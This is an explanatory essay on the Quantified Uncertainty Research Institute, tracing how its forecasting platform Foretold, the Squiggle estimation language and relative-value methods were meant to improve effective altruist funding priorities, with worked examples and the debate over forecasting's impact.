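# How the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute expected estimation tools to improve longtermist priorities

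## What QURI was and how it expected to have an impact

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) was a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that did research on forecasting and built software for making estimates under uncertainty. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019 and ran it for about seven years. It has been in maintenance mode since June 2026. Gooen (2026) wrote in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would keep its main software running but build nothing new and do no further research. He stayed on as board president. QURI no longer has full-time employees, and its committed funding covers servers, upkeep and bookkeeping for at least four years.

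The mission on QURI's *About* page was to advance forecasting and epistemics (roughly, how people and institutions form and check their beliefs) and so improve the long-term future of humanity. The wording comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the projects that do the most good per unit of money or time. Many of its members are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Both ideas make prioritization very important, which means deciding which problems, projects or grants should get limited money and labour. Someone who wants to do the most good for the next few centuries, rather than just some good, has to compare, say, a pandemic-prevention project with a fellowship in AI safety, and there is rarely a measured outcome to compare them by.

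QURI proposed making estimates despite the uncertainty and stating how uncertain they were. Its tools worked with probability distributions, which describe how likely each possible value of an uncertain quantity is. A grantmaker who writes that a project "will reach 1,000 people" doesn't show how sure she is. If she instead gives a 5% chance to fewer than 100 people, a 5% chance to more than 5,000, and a 90% chance to the range between, a colleague can say exactly where he disagrees, and anyone can score her estimate once the actual number is known.

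According to QURI's early account of its history, the institute began as a legal home for Gooen's projects and for Parallel Forecast, a venture by Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros, who both sat on the board. Gooen had already made Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells hold distributions, and had worked on forecasting at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He left there in 2020 to work on QURI full-time. Nuño Sempere joined that year as a researcher, and Slava Matyuhin followed in 2022 as a software engineer. QURI had two staff in late 2021, and in the last year it was mainly Gooen. The staff wrote more than 90 posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and built a forecasting platform (Foretold), an estimation language (Squiggle) and a tool that reviews blog posts using language models (RoastMyPost).

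QURI's intended audience is less clear. Its early statements had the much more ambitious aim of reaching governments and large foundations, but Gooen wrote in 2026 that his main goal had been to help researchers among effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community with an interest in better reasoning. He also suspected that a commercial version of the software would have served them worse. By then the focus had narrowed further. The Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen* page, which covers a 2026 grant, describes him as building tools to improve how the AI safety community prioritizes research.

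### From a tool to the long-term future

Public annual plans are hard to find. None of the titles in Gooen's list of forum posts from 2014 to 2025 is one, so a reader has to piece the case together from a grant application, a vision page and scattered posts. The plainest statement of the aim is in the application, parts of which appear in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report. "The main aim of EA forecasting would be to better prioritize EA actions," Gooen wrote there. Together the documents amount to a theory of change, an organisation's account of the steps by which its work is supposed to produce the good it aims at. It goes something like this:

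1. Someone builds a tool for forecasting or estimation.
2. Someone uses the tool to produce an estimate that bears on a real decision.
3. A person with money or labour to allocate sees the estimate.
4. That person moves some of the money or labour to a better project than they would otherwise have chosen.
5. The better project improves the long-term future.

QURI had full control only over building its tools. For the tools to have an impact, people also had to make estimates with them, and those estimates had to reach funders before grants were made. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* sets out similar conditions for forecasts. The questions have to bear on important decisions, the forecasts have to be accurate and trustworthy enough, and decision-makers have to be willing to use them. It suggests that crowd forecasting could be useful for such decisions but reports knowing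 of few cases where it had been. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is harsher and sees no proof that forecasting has led to better decisions at all. Both give impressions of a whole field rather than counts of decisions, and a funder who changes her mind after reading a forecast may not record it. Still, if the effect were large and common, people inside the movement should be able to name examples.

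The last step differs from the others because its result lies decades or centuries away, so nobody can check it by waiting. QURI adopted this step from longtermism as a premise and worked on the earlier ones.

### Why QURI thought better tools would matter

QURI explained its reasons most fully in *Vision*, an undated page that must be from 2020 or soon after, because it counts COVID among very recent setbacks. QURI argued that humanity's success over the next few hundred years will depend heavily on its ability to coordinate and make good decisions, and that more effective governments and philanthropies would make society more resilient to many kinds of challenge. This argument is attractive because better judgment should help with whichever danger turns up, while a funder who works on one danger has to be right about which danger matters.

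QURI considered an obvious objection, that governments had just shown organisational decision-making to be hopeless. It granted that Brexit, Trump and the handling of COVID were setbacks, but pointed to other world leaders, the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism, as better examples. This answer is weak because it shows that some institutions do well, but not that estimation tools were the reason or would improve the others.

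QURI wrote that whether innovation would help "isn't clear, but there is promising evidence." Most of that evidence was that the relevant fields and technologies were new. The internet is young, and so is the research on superforecasting, which found people who predict world events unusually well. Programming languages for probabilistic reasoning had matured only in the previous decade or so, and AI was advancing quickly. A young field may have easy discoveries left, which is a fair reason to experiment but a weaker reason to expect success. The superforecasting results also bear only on how accurate an estimate can be, and whether anyone acts on it is a separate question.

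QURI also wanted technology that could "heavily scale in the next 5 to 30 years". A program can serve another analyst at almost no extra cost, while a consultant has to start again with each foundation. The ten-year wish list included open-source tools for analysts, forecasts on demand, checks on other groups' models, and a rubric for scoring EA projects, with a review committee and prizes for projects that scored well. QURI also planned to use its techniques heavily on itself.

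The page is just as specific about what QURI would not do. It ruled out a primary focus on machine learning for the next 5 to 10 years, on the grounds that it could not compete with OpenAI for talent and that most such work needs plenty of ordinary code and methods around it. It hoped machine learning would greatly augment its methods later, so its eventual turn to language models was earlier than planned but hardly a reversal. It also excluded:

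- long government consulting contracts
- experiments costing $3 million or more
- psychology experiments on why people decide badly
- mathematics or philosophy that fewer than ten academics a year would use
- anything likely to take more than five years to become useful

Some of these choices affect whether anyone would use the output. QURI assumed that its users could have an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, or something similar, and could spend one to six months in training. That is a lot to ask of a busy grantmaker, though less so of a research team that reports to one. QURI also expected to spend no more than 30% of its effort on marketing and education in its first few years, though it admitted that marketing "could hypothetically be a huge challenge". If organisations ignored its platform, QURI planned to recruit outside forecasters to answer the questions that mattered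 to those organisations, without needing much cooperation from them. That would produce the estimates but wouldn't get anyone to read them.

### Sempere's two pathways

*Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation* (Sempere, 2021), written in November 2021 as part of QURI's strategy work, tried to make these connections explicit. It described two main routes for forecasting, which can influence decisions and can identify good forecasters who then go on to do valuable things. The second route is easy to overlook, and it does not require any funder to read a forecast. In the comments, Misha Yagudin, who had been forecasting for about six months, reported deferring less to community consensus after finding that so many participants on two forecasting platforms did badly, and counted this as a significant personal benefit. This is a loose example and one person's testimony, but counting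 changed grants would miss such an effect.

In Sempere's account, evaluation, meaning a structured assessment of a project or organisation, turns up criticisms and makes explicit what people had previously judged by intuition. This can improve the execution of work that was going to happen anyway, or improve prioritization by helping people tell stronger options from weaker ones. Sempere suspected that prioritization would matter more, because criticism might not lead to better execution. That seems right, since a project team can ignore a critical review, but a funder can respond to it by moving money without the team's agreement.

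Sempere worried most that people might take noisy evaluations too seriously, "outsourcing too much of their thinking to imperfect evaluators". He worried less that people would ignore them, since readers had received some of his evaluations fairly warmly and funders seemed keen to pay for more. A commenter, Linch, replied in January 2022 that this was not much evidence. Funders might pay on the off-chance that an evaluation proves useful, or to be known for funding evaluations, and still be less willing to change course than they should be. Some funders could rely on evaluations too much and others too little. Linch's point is the more serious problem for the argument for QURI, because it means that funders' willingness to pay, the most convenient sign that the work was having an effect, is not a reliable one.

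Sempere was also sceptical about national governments, writing that people had been trying to bring forecasting methods into the US government since at least 1964 and had mostly failed. Since QURI also refused long government contracts, its realistic audience was effective altruist funders and researchers, despite the wider hopes on its vision page. He also drew diagrams for QURI itself and for software, which later became QURI's main activity, but he was "significantly less satisfied with them" and found the software one fairly abstract.

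### The arithmetic of leverage

A group this small could only justify itself by leverage, that is, by improving the use of much larger sums than it spent. A simple formula captures the idea:

Annual gain = money steered × chance that the output changes the decision × proportional gain when it does

The "gain" here is in equivalent dollars, so a 20% gain means that the redirected money does as much good as 20% more money would have done in its original use. As an example with invented figures, suppose a tool-building group costs $300,000 a year and serves a funder who gives away $10 million a year. If the group's estimates redirect 5% of that money with a 20% gain, the total gain is $10 million × 5% × 20% = $100,000, a third of what the group costs. At the same percentages, the gain would be $1 million for a funder who gives away $100 million a year, and the group would break even with a funder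 who gives away $30 million a year.

Scale mattered so much to the argument because the cost of the tool hardly depends on how much money it helps allocate. A group that loses money on one small fund can therefore recover its costs several times over across a whole movement. The gains also add up over time. If the group built its tool in one year and the $10 million funder kept using it, three years of gains would cover the cost of building it, excluding maintenance.

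The middle factor is uptake, the use of a tool's output by someone whose decision it could change. An estimate that a funder commissions, reads and admires adds nothing to uptake if the funder would have made the same grant without it. This is Linch's objection in numerical form. Because the factors multiply, no amount of money or accuracy can make up for zero uptake.

An effective altruist might reply that 20% is far too low. If the best projects do ten times as much good as the typical one, moving money from a typical project to one of the best is a 900% gain, and the $10 million funder's annual gain comes to $4.5 million. QURI could then succeed with very little uptake, since changing how that funder spends one dollar in 300 would cover the budget. But this requires estimates good enough to tell the best projects from the typical ones, in a field where outcomes are hard to observe, and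 Sempere's warning applies here. Suppose that half of the changed decisions are 20% better and half are 10% worse, because the funder trusted a bad estimate. The average gain falls to 5%, and the $100 million funder's annual gain falls to $250,000, which no longer covers the budget. If the estimates make decisions worse on average, more uptake increases the harm.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended Gooen's 2019 grant, saw uptake as the main risk from the start. He liked the work and thought online tools for intellectual progress were a promising area, but he warned in the Long-Term Future Fund report that getting people to actually use such products "turns out to be very hard". In his application, Gooen proposed to track short-term progress by user activity, upvotes on the rationalist site LessWrong and feedback from EA researchers, and to evaluate the project properly in the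 medium to long term. User activity and upvotes are easy to collect and show whether people are paying attention, but they don't measure whether the tools changed where any grants went.

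## Forecasting platforms as a way to extend scarce judgment

Foretold, the product that Habryka feared people wouldn't use, was a forecasting website that Gooen opened to the public in 2019. It grew out of an idea he had published the year before, called "prediction-augmented evaluation". Funders and researchers often know someone whose judgment they trust, but that person has time to assess only a few of the things they care about. Gooen suggested that other people could predict the trusted person's judgments, which would make it possible to apply one evaluator's standards to hundreds of items.

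### Predicting the evaluator

Gooen's example was Samantha, an imaginary reviewer who scores research papers from 1 to 10 and whose reviews many people trust. The scheme would work like this:

1. Forecasters get a month to study 100 papers. For each one they submit a probability distribution over the scores Samantha might give it.
2. A random draw then picks 10 of the papers.
3. Samantha reviews those 10, and the organisers score the forecasters on them.
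4. For the other 90 papers, the forecasters' combined prediction stands in for her review.

The draw comes after the forecasts so that forecasters don't know which papers will count and have a reason to be careful with all of them. After a few batches, outsiders can see how closely the forecasts match Samantha's judgments, and therefore how much to trust the forecasts for papers she never reads.

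If Samantha spends 4 hours on each of 100 papers, she needs 400 hours. If she reviews only 10, she can spend 40 hours on each in the same total time, which gives the forecasters much better judgments to predict.

That sum leaves out the cost of paying forecasters. Suppose the organisers pay up to $100 for a good forecast on each paper that Samantha reviews. If each paper has a 10% chance of review, a forecaster can expect to earn at most $10 for careful work on any one of them. If the list grows to 1,000 papers and she still reviews 10, the chance falls to 1%, and the organisers have to offer up to $1,000 per reviewed paper to keep the same incentive. The total prize money therefore grows with the list, even though Samantha's hours don't. Gooen and his collaborators accepted this and described the method as moving the bottleneck from a few researchers to prize money and competent forecasters.

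The forecasters predict Samantha's opinion of a paper, which may differ from its real quality. Predicting her opinion makes vague questions usable, such as how valuable a project was, because the forecasts can be checked against her answer. It also means good forecasters will reproduce her biases. Gooen preferred an organisation to an individual as the evaluator, since individuals drop out, and hoped to find evaluators whom groups with very different opinions would all trust.

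Of the uses Gooen listed, estimating the marginal impact of projects is the closest to prioritization. He was keen on it, though he expected that publishing estimates that really mattered would make people angry. A commenter argued that if forecasters are paid only for projects that a funder later chooses, they have a reason to overstate a project's value. Random review avoids this problem for finished papers, but a grant that was never made has no results to review. Gooen answered that experiments would settle such problems better than theory.

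He already expected AI systems to take over forecasting from people. Human forecasters would get the system started, and once they had made enough predictions, developers could train machine-learning agents on those predictions.

### Foretold and its first grants

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Gooen $70,000 in April 2019, mostly to pay for programming, after an earlier $20,000. Habryka worried about uptake because two earlier tools had struggled to attract users. The makers of PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions, had found it hard to get people to use it. Habryka thought Gooen's own Guesstimate was well made, but it had faltered because it had too few users and too little interest from industry. He recommended the grant anyway. He expected many failures before good platforms were built, and he noted that the Good Judgment Project, the forecasting tournament behind the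 superforecasting research, had attracted plenty of forecasters.

Most forecasting sites at the time accepted only yes-or-no questions, multiple choice or simple distributions. Gooen's launch announcement promised three improvements:

- **Full distributions.** Forecasters could enter a distribution of any shape, using an editor adapted from Guesstimate.
- **Private communities.** Several EA organisations had told Gooen that they forecast internally, almost all of them in Google Docs, and easy privacy seemed to be one of the main things they lacked.
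- **Bots.** Programs could submit forecasts and earn their own scores.

By then he had spent about $25,000 of the $90,000. He left the site's purpose open and hoped to learn over the coming years which uses were most promising, which is a reasonable way to run an experiment. Members of several organisations had also said they would use Foretold once it had certain features, though such statements are weak evidence that they would.

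### The Van Nostrand experiment

Gooen and his collaborators tested the method on Foretold in 2019. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for testing books by checking a sample of their claims. She took 10 claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrial development in Western Europe since 1750. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, or prior, as a distribution, usually over how credible she would find the claim after more research.

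Nineteen forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude after spending about 45 minutes on each claim. The organisers had recruited them from EA-adjacent events and other forecasting platforms, and they ranged from people as skilled as superforecasters to people who were merely comfortable with numbers. Each earned a base sum, plus a payment that depended on how far they beat the group's combined forecast. Eight of the 10 claims were chosen at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours judging them. Before she began, the organisers gave her the forecasters' sources and models but removed their probabilities and general opinions. Once she had her answers, she could read the removed material and revise them, but she changed none.

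The organisers measured accuracy with a version of the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The network group's combined forecast averaged about −0.5. In base 2, that is roughly the score for giving 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens (log₂ 0.7 ≈ −0.51). Van Nostrand's own priors averaged about −4, roughly the score for giving 5% or 6% to an event that happens. The comparison is loose because she answered with whole probability distributions.

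The organisers later added a group of online crowdworkers, who also averaged about −4. They had several disadvantages. Nobody told them whose judgment they were predicting, they earned about $15 an hour with a $35 bonus for the top three, and they put in less effort than the network group. The gap between the groups is also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals overlapped for most of the experiment.

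A forecast from the network group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the value of everyone's time except the organisers'. To measure the benefit, the organisers treated the average of her final distribution as the right answer and compared how much the forecasters had improved on her prior with how much she had. Benefit divided by cost was 0.72 or 0.73, which implies that the forecasters supplied about 87% as much information as she did (0.72 × 1.2 ≈ 0.86 and 0.73 × 1.2 ≈ 0.88). The ratio for the crowdworkers was negative, so using their central estimates would have been worse than using her three-minute guesses.

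On these figures, asking Van Nostrand was cheaper than asking the network group. But most of the group's gain came from the first two predictions on each question. If the 19 forecasters cost about the same each, two of them would cost about 13% as much as asking her (120% × 2/19) and supply at least half of that 87%, or more than three times as much information per dollar as asking her. Two forecasters picked at random would probably do worse, because the first person to predict on most questions was also one of the best in the group.

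The early gain may partly reflect wider distributions rather than better judgment. The log score heavily penalises narrow distributions that miss, and averaging two or three people's distributions produces a wider one. The organisers thought most of the value might have come from this added uncertainty, and they found that mixing in a flat distribution would have improved the forecasts. If they were right, part of the improvement from −4 to −0.5 came from correcting overconfidence that Van Nostrand could have fixed herself in seconds by widening her priors.

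The organisers called the work an exploration and had planned no control group. In the two smaller trials they ran beforehand, the forecasts had matched the evaluator's judgments poorly. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources, which may have pulled her towards their answers. A commenter pointed out that she and the network group came from much the same community and might share its biases, which would make her easier for them to predict without making either side more accurate. Her judgments stayed consistent when she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the rest a week later, but this doesn't show that they were correct.

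A small group was able to predict a trusted researcher's judgments on eight questions about economic history. It is much less clear whether this would work for grants, and the organisers gave a good reason for doubt. A crowd predicting a venture capitalist's decisions on 100 startups could answer "no investment" every time, be right 99 times, and miss the one company that would have made all the money. Similarly, if the best longtermist projects are many times better than typical ones, a crowd could predict a grantmaker's decisions very accurately and still be useless to her.

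One reader asked to see the same set-up tried on grantmaking, which would have tested QURI's argument much more directly. In 2022 a researcher at Rethink Priorities, an EA research group, proposed a version in which forecasters would predict what evaluators would say about a project five years after its grant, but judged that existing systems weren't ready for it. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, later ran a related pilot with the Federation of American Scientists, in which forecasters estimated the expected value of research proposals. *The Rationale Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* quotes a complaint from the pilot that the proposals lacked detail on methods and preliminary work, and grant applications often lack as much detail.

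### Incentives, and finding forecasts that already exist

Because forecasters were paid to beat the group, anyone who shared a useful fact improved the group's forecast and so reduced their own pay. Several wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would see them, but they didn't build on one another's work.

Sempere and Alex Lawsen examined such problems across several platforms in a 2021 paper. Among other things, they argued that tournaments with prizes for the top few places reward people for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose 20 forecasters believe each of five independent events has an 80% chance. If they all report 80%, each has about a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. If one of them instead reports 99% on every question, she wins outright whenever all five events happen, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Her expected log score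 is much worse, but her chance of the prize is more than six times as high. A funder who reads her forecasts will think the events are nearly certain.

In 2021, Sempere also launched Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many platforms. It saved researchers from checking each site, but it could only find questions that someone had already asked. Few people ask public questions about a small grant. QURI eventually wound down both Metaforecast and Foretold.

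### Was software what forecasting lacked?

In a recorded conversation in 2019, the LessWrong member Vaniver questioned whether better tools would help at all. Vaniver said that prediction markets are easy to run, and that most of the places that could use them still don't, for reasons other than a shortage of engineers. Gooen had mentioned businesses that bought professional forecasts and then didn't know what to do with a figure like 87%. Vaniver thought this was the real obstacle, since an executive given that figure still makes the decision in her own head. Vaniver also doubted that people could forecast what they cared about. The LessWrong team could predict how many posts the site would have, but they couldn't tell from that number whether the site was any good.

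Gooen replied that people were writing off the field after very few serious attempts. He estimated that PredictionBook had taken one or two years of engineering and Metaculus three to five, and that a commercial alternative cost at least $400 a month. Some organisations had looked at the existing tools, found them inadequate and carried on making internal predictions without them. An audience member added that four friends wondering when people would next climb Everest had no quick way to record their probability distributions privately.

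Vaniver answered with a saying attributed to Nintendo, that a game that isn't fun with a programmer's rough artwork won't be fun when finished. By that reasoning, if forecasting were easy in the ways that mattered, the crude early versions would have caught on. This seems right for ordinary companies. It is harder to judge for the EA organisations that forecast in Google Docs, because they clearly wanted forecasts but were managing without Foretold.

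Vaniver became more optimistic about EA users during the conversation, because they were more willing to use such a tool and a handful of them directed a great deal of money. Making those few slightly more effective could pay for the software. Vaniver compared it to an obscure program for Wall Street traders that covers its costs with a single customer.

Vaniver suggested two things that would change Gooen's mind, and Gooen agreed with both. He would switch projects if he saw a better tool to build for effective altruists, or any other project with a higher expected value. He would give up if one or two strong programming teams had tried several of these ideas creatively and failed. He added that if people hated using the software, it would do badly whatever the application. He thought it likely that something in the area would prove useful, but very possible that finding it would take too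 many resources. He didn't say how few users or changed grants would make him count Foretold as a failure.

### Did forecasting earn its funding?

The same disagreement returned in 2026 with far more money at stake. Marcus, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that EA funders had spent nearly $100 million on the field and should stop. Foretold's $90,000 is less than a thousandth of that, so the total hardly reflects on QURI, but Marcus did mention Squiggle, and his argument still applies to QURI. He thought that forecasting's supporters had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to solve with it, and that funders who back projects that are unlikely to succeed have to drop the ones that fail. He added that if forecasts were useful, funders would mostly be paying for forecasts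 on important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and tools.

He also called forecasting a game that feels like work. A commenter on the 2024 announcement *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program Forecasting* had similarly admitted to being "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and then Manifold. User activity, Gooen's short-term measure, is therefore even weaker, because a compulsive user counts as much as a grantmaker with a decision to make.

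Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gave the fullest reply in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop* (2026). He wrote that FRI's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and US national security officials, but that he couldn't share most of the details. His best public example was a tournament on existential risk, in which forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks. FRI was told that this prediction helped prompt a large funder to request proposals for better benchmarks, the kind of changed decision QURI hoped for. Rosenberg also conceded that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream" he had for it.

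One critic in the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated* objected that it isn't enough to say that forecasts informed a policy, since the influence could have been harmful. Rosenberg answered that FRI had shown its confidential cases to its funders, who could assess them. Secrecy is a fair explanation for the shortage of public examples from work with AI companies and governments, but a weaker one for EA grantmaking, where funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund publish their reasons for individual grants. The shortage there is therefore stronger evidence of limited impact.

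Other forecasters accepted part of the criticism. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting services, agreed that the field had received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, platforms and research. He thought funders had never paid for the work of bringing forecasts into real decisions. A researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. While investigating a grant to a think tank, he had found that almost everyone he spoke to valued the forecasts less than the process of making them, which forces people to ask useful questions and bring disagreements into the open. If they are right, forecasting mainly benefits the people who make the estimates, and a funder who only receives estimates from a platform misses most of the benefit.

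Marcus thought that asking three smart people would do as well as a crowd. The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science studies, replied that this was itself a finding of forecasting research. In her data, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and averaging just five achieved most of that reduction. In the Van Nostrand experiment, too, most of the gain came from two predictions. Small panels may therefore provide much of the benefit that large platforms were built to provide.

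On LessWrong, in another thread on Marcus's post, Eli Lifland distinguished between quick numerical forecasts pooled from many people and long studies such as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario he helped write. He agreed that the quick forecasts hadn't had a great track record so far, but expected them to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer and the important questions become easier to define.

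The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was already pulling back. It had planned to grant $8–10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, but in February 2026 it added a note to its *Request for Proposals* that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer projects than it had announced. The fund closed on March 30, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other programs, including its fund for AI risk.

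## Squiggle and putting numbers on the value of projects

To compare projects, a grantmaker needs to know how much good each would do as well as how likely it is to succeed. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of reaching its goal and project B has a 10% chance. B is still the better grant if its goal would do 20 times as much good, because 10% × 20 = 2, while 80% × 1 = 0.8. Forecasting sites mostly collect probabilities like these, so someone still has to estimate the relative value of the goals. That usually means breaking the value of each goal into parts, estimating each part and combining the estimates in a model. Software for writing such models became a larger part of QURI's work from 2022.

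### From Guesstimate to Squiggle

The Guesstimate spreadsheet could already do this for small models. According to QURI's history, Gooen founded Guesstimate as a startup in 2016, mainly to help effective altruists compare causes, and it became part of QURI in 2023. A user types "5 to 10" in one cell and refers to that cell in another. The program then finds the range of the result by repeatedly drawing random values from the inputs.

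Squiggle turned the same notation into a programming language. Gooen wrote in *Squiggle Overview* (2021) that he had spent several years on the text editor for distributions in Guesstimate and Foretold and had recently added programming features to it. He hoped forecasters would one day use Squiggle to submit complex predictions on Foretold. Squiggle began partly as a way to improve forecasting. A forecaster could write one function that gives a distribution for every future date instead of answering a separate question about each.

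By the public release in August 2022, QURI was justifying Squiggle more as a way to make models that other people could check. It admitted in *Announcing Squiggle Early Access* that a programming language for one community might seem absurd, but the main alternatives were expensive commercial risk-analysis programs, and readers can't easily audit a model if they have to buy software to run it. Squiggle was free and ran in a web browser. It could handle larger models than Guesstimate, and because the models were plain text, colleagues could review changes to them as programmers do. When a commenter asked why anyone would prefer it to Stan or PyMC3, two established statistical modelling tools, the reply was that those tools suit the analysis of large datasets, while Squiggle was for "intuitive personal estimation" and was easier to learn and read.

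QURI's demonstration model estimates the number of piano tuners in New York City from the population, the share of people with pianos and the number of pianos per tuner. Its ranges imply a median of about four tuners, which is surely too low. The error comes from a line that sets the number of pianos per tuner at 2,000 to 50,000. Someone who tunes four a day would need about 50 years to tune 50,000. The model is a toy, but it illustrates the benefit QURI had in mind, since a reader who doubts the answer can find the assumption responsible and change it.

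QURI also argued that one careful estimate could serve many decisions if other people could reuse it. In August 2023 it launched Squiggle Hub, a website for storing and sharing models. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes an imagined case in which Ovidia estimates the value of technical AI alignment, AI policy and biosafety over the next 10 years. Eskil imports her estimates into a model that ranks specific donations, and his ranking updates whenever she revises them. At launch, though, models couldn't import code from each other, so Eskil would have had to copy and paste.

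### A short model

Suppose a funder is considering a $20,000 grant for a database that would save researchers time. In Squiggle the model takes four lines:

```
researchers = 100 to 1000
hoursSavedEach = 1 to 10
costInThousands = 20
researchers * hoursSavedEach / costInThousands
```

The documentation page Squiggle's *Dist* defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal distribution with its 5th percentile at the first number and its 95th at the second. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. The median of "100 to 1000" is therefore the square root of 100 × 1,000, or about 316. The mean is higher, because the values above the median stretch much further than the values below it:

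σ = ln(1000 / 100) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.70

mean = 316 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 404

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the centre of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. The expected number of researchers is 404, but an analyst who gives a single best guess might say 316, or might take the midpoint and say 550.

The gap widens when the model multiplies two such quantities. The median result is 50 hours saved per $1,000, and the mean is about 82. If another grant would reliably save 65 hours per $1,000, a funder who multiplied medians would reject the database, while one who used the mean would fund it. Funding many grants like the database would save more hours on average than the reliable option, though each would have about a 60% chance of saving fewer.

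The "to" shorthand also can't represent harm, because it doesn't accept zero or negative numbers. An analyst who thinks a project might do harm has to add that possibility separately. If there is a 90% chance of a benefit of 100 to 1,000 and a 10% chance of a harm of 1,000 to 10,000, the expected value is 0.9 × 404 − 0.1 × 4,040, or about −40. An analyst going by expected value would therefore reject the project, even though it would probably do good.

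### Comparing projects with each other

Hours saved is a convenient unit, but no unit is obvious for comparing an AI policy seminar with a research fellowship. Some longtermists use reductions in the chance of human extinction, but estimates in that unit are often uncertain by a factor of 1,000 or more. In May 2023 QURI proposed recording relative values instead, which express one project's value as a multiple of another's and include the uncertainty of that multiple.

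Suppose an analyst is comparing two fellowships that train AI safety researchers. Fellowship A will train 20 to 30 people and fellowship B will train 10 to 15. Nobody knows what a trained researcher is worth, so the analyst puts it at 1 to 1,000 units. A's total value is then roughly 24 to 25,000 units and B's is roughly 12 to 12,000. Someone who sees only those two ranges and treats them as independent would conclude that B has about a 41% chance of being the better project.

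That conclusion is wrong, because the worth of a researcher is the same unknown number in both totals. If it is high, both fellowships are very valuable, and if it is low, neither is. In the ratio it cancels:

value of A / value of B = (people A trains × worth of each) / (people B trains × worth of each) = people A trains / people B trains

The ratio has a median of 2 and a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 2.7, so A is almost certainly better. To calculate this correctly, software must draw one value for the worth of a researcher in each simulated case and use it for both fellowships.

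A relative value function takes the names of any two projects and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values. The analyst doesn't have to write out every pair. QURI's example with four items used about four lines of estimates to fill a table of 16 comparisons, and the same method would cover 4,950 pairs for 100 projects. Different people could also estimate different groups of projects and combine their estimates through a few shared items. QURI had in mind uses as large as estimating the total value of all effective altruist projects.

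Commenters questioned how new this was, and one suggested that the table might just display an ordinary utility function, which gives every outcome a value. QURI largely agreed about the table but said the harder problem was storing the estimates in a way that preserved the links between them. A funder also can't use a ratio alone to decide whether to fund a project, because two people can agree that A is worth twice as much as B while one of them thinks both are harmful. She has to compare them with something she already understands, such as giving the same money to a project she trusts.

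### What happened when researchers supplied the numbers

Before QURI proposed these functions, Sempere tried to get relative values directly from people. In his first exercise, six researchers (Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Gooen) each spent an hour or two comparing 15 research documents. They used an app that showed two documents at a time, and entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. Sempere gave one document, the reference, a value of 1 and followed every chain of comparisons that led to it. If a document was 60 times as valuable as the reference by one chain, 20 times by another and 25 times by direct comparison, he took the geometric mean, ∛(60 × 20 × 25) ≈ 31.

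The answers were much less consistent than Sempere had hoped. Yagudin's comparisons of neighbouring documents implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but when he compared the two directly, he put it at 33 times. Moorhouse's values spanned about 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and Leech's almost 13. A wide span isn't necessarily a mistake. One commenter defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. But multiplying such factors also multiplies their errors. Sempere guessed that funders were just as inconsistent, which was one reason he wanted to support or partly automate their judgments.

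In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) tried a more careful version on nine grants. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, joined by Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. They estimated how valuable each grant had turned out to be, counting only what wouldn't have happened without it. Most of them did this twice, first with the app and then with a tree that compared each grant to a reference grant and the reference grants to a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They then looked at both sets of answers, made a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again.

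Sempere could compare the two methods for five of the researchers. In 19 of 45 cases, the same person's two 90% intervals for the same grant didn't overlap. That should have been rare if the intervals had accurately reflected each researcher's uncertainty.

After the discussion, the participants' estimates mostly agreed, but only in the sense that their intervals overlapped, which wide intervals easily do. For the grant to GovAI, a group at Oxford that studies AI governance, one interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from −16 to 54. Sempere considered the convergence only weak evidence of accuracy, since it could reflect shared knowledge or social pressure.

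The results would still matter a great deal to a funder if they were roughly right. Many participants attributed most of the value to a single grant and almost none to several others. Before the discussion, one participant attributed 71% of the total value to GovAI, which had received about a tenth of the money. That implies the GovAI grant did about 20 times as much good per dollar as the other grants combined. QURI's case for leverage depended on differences of this kind.

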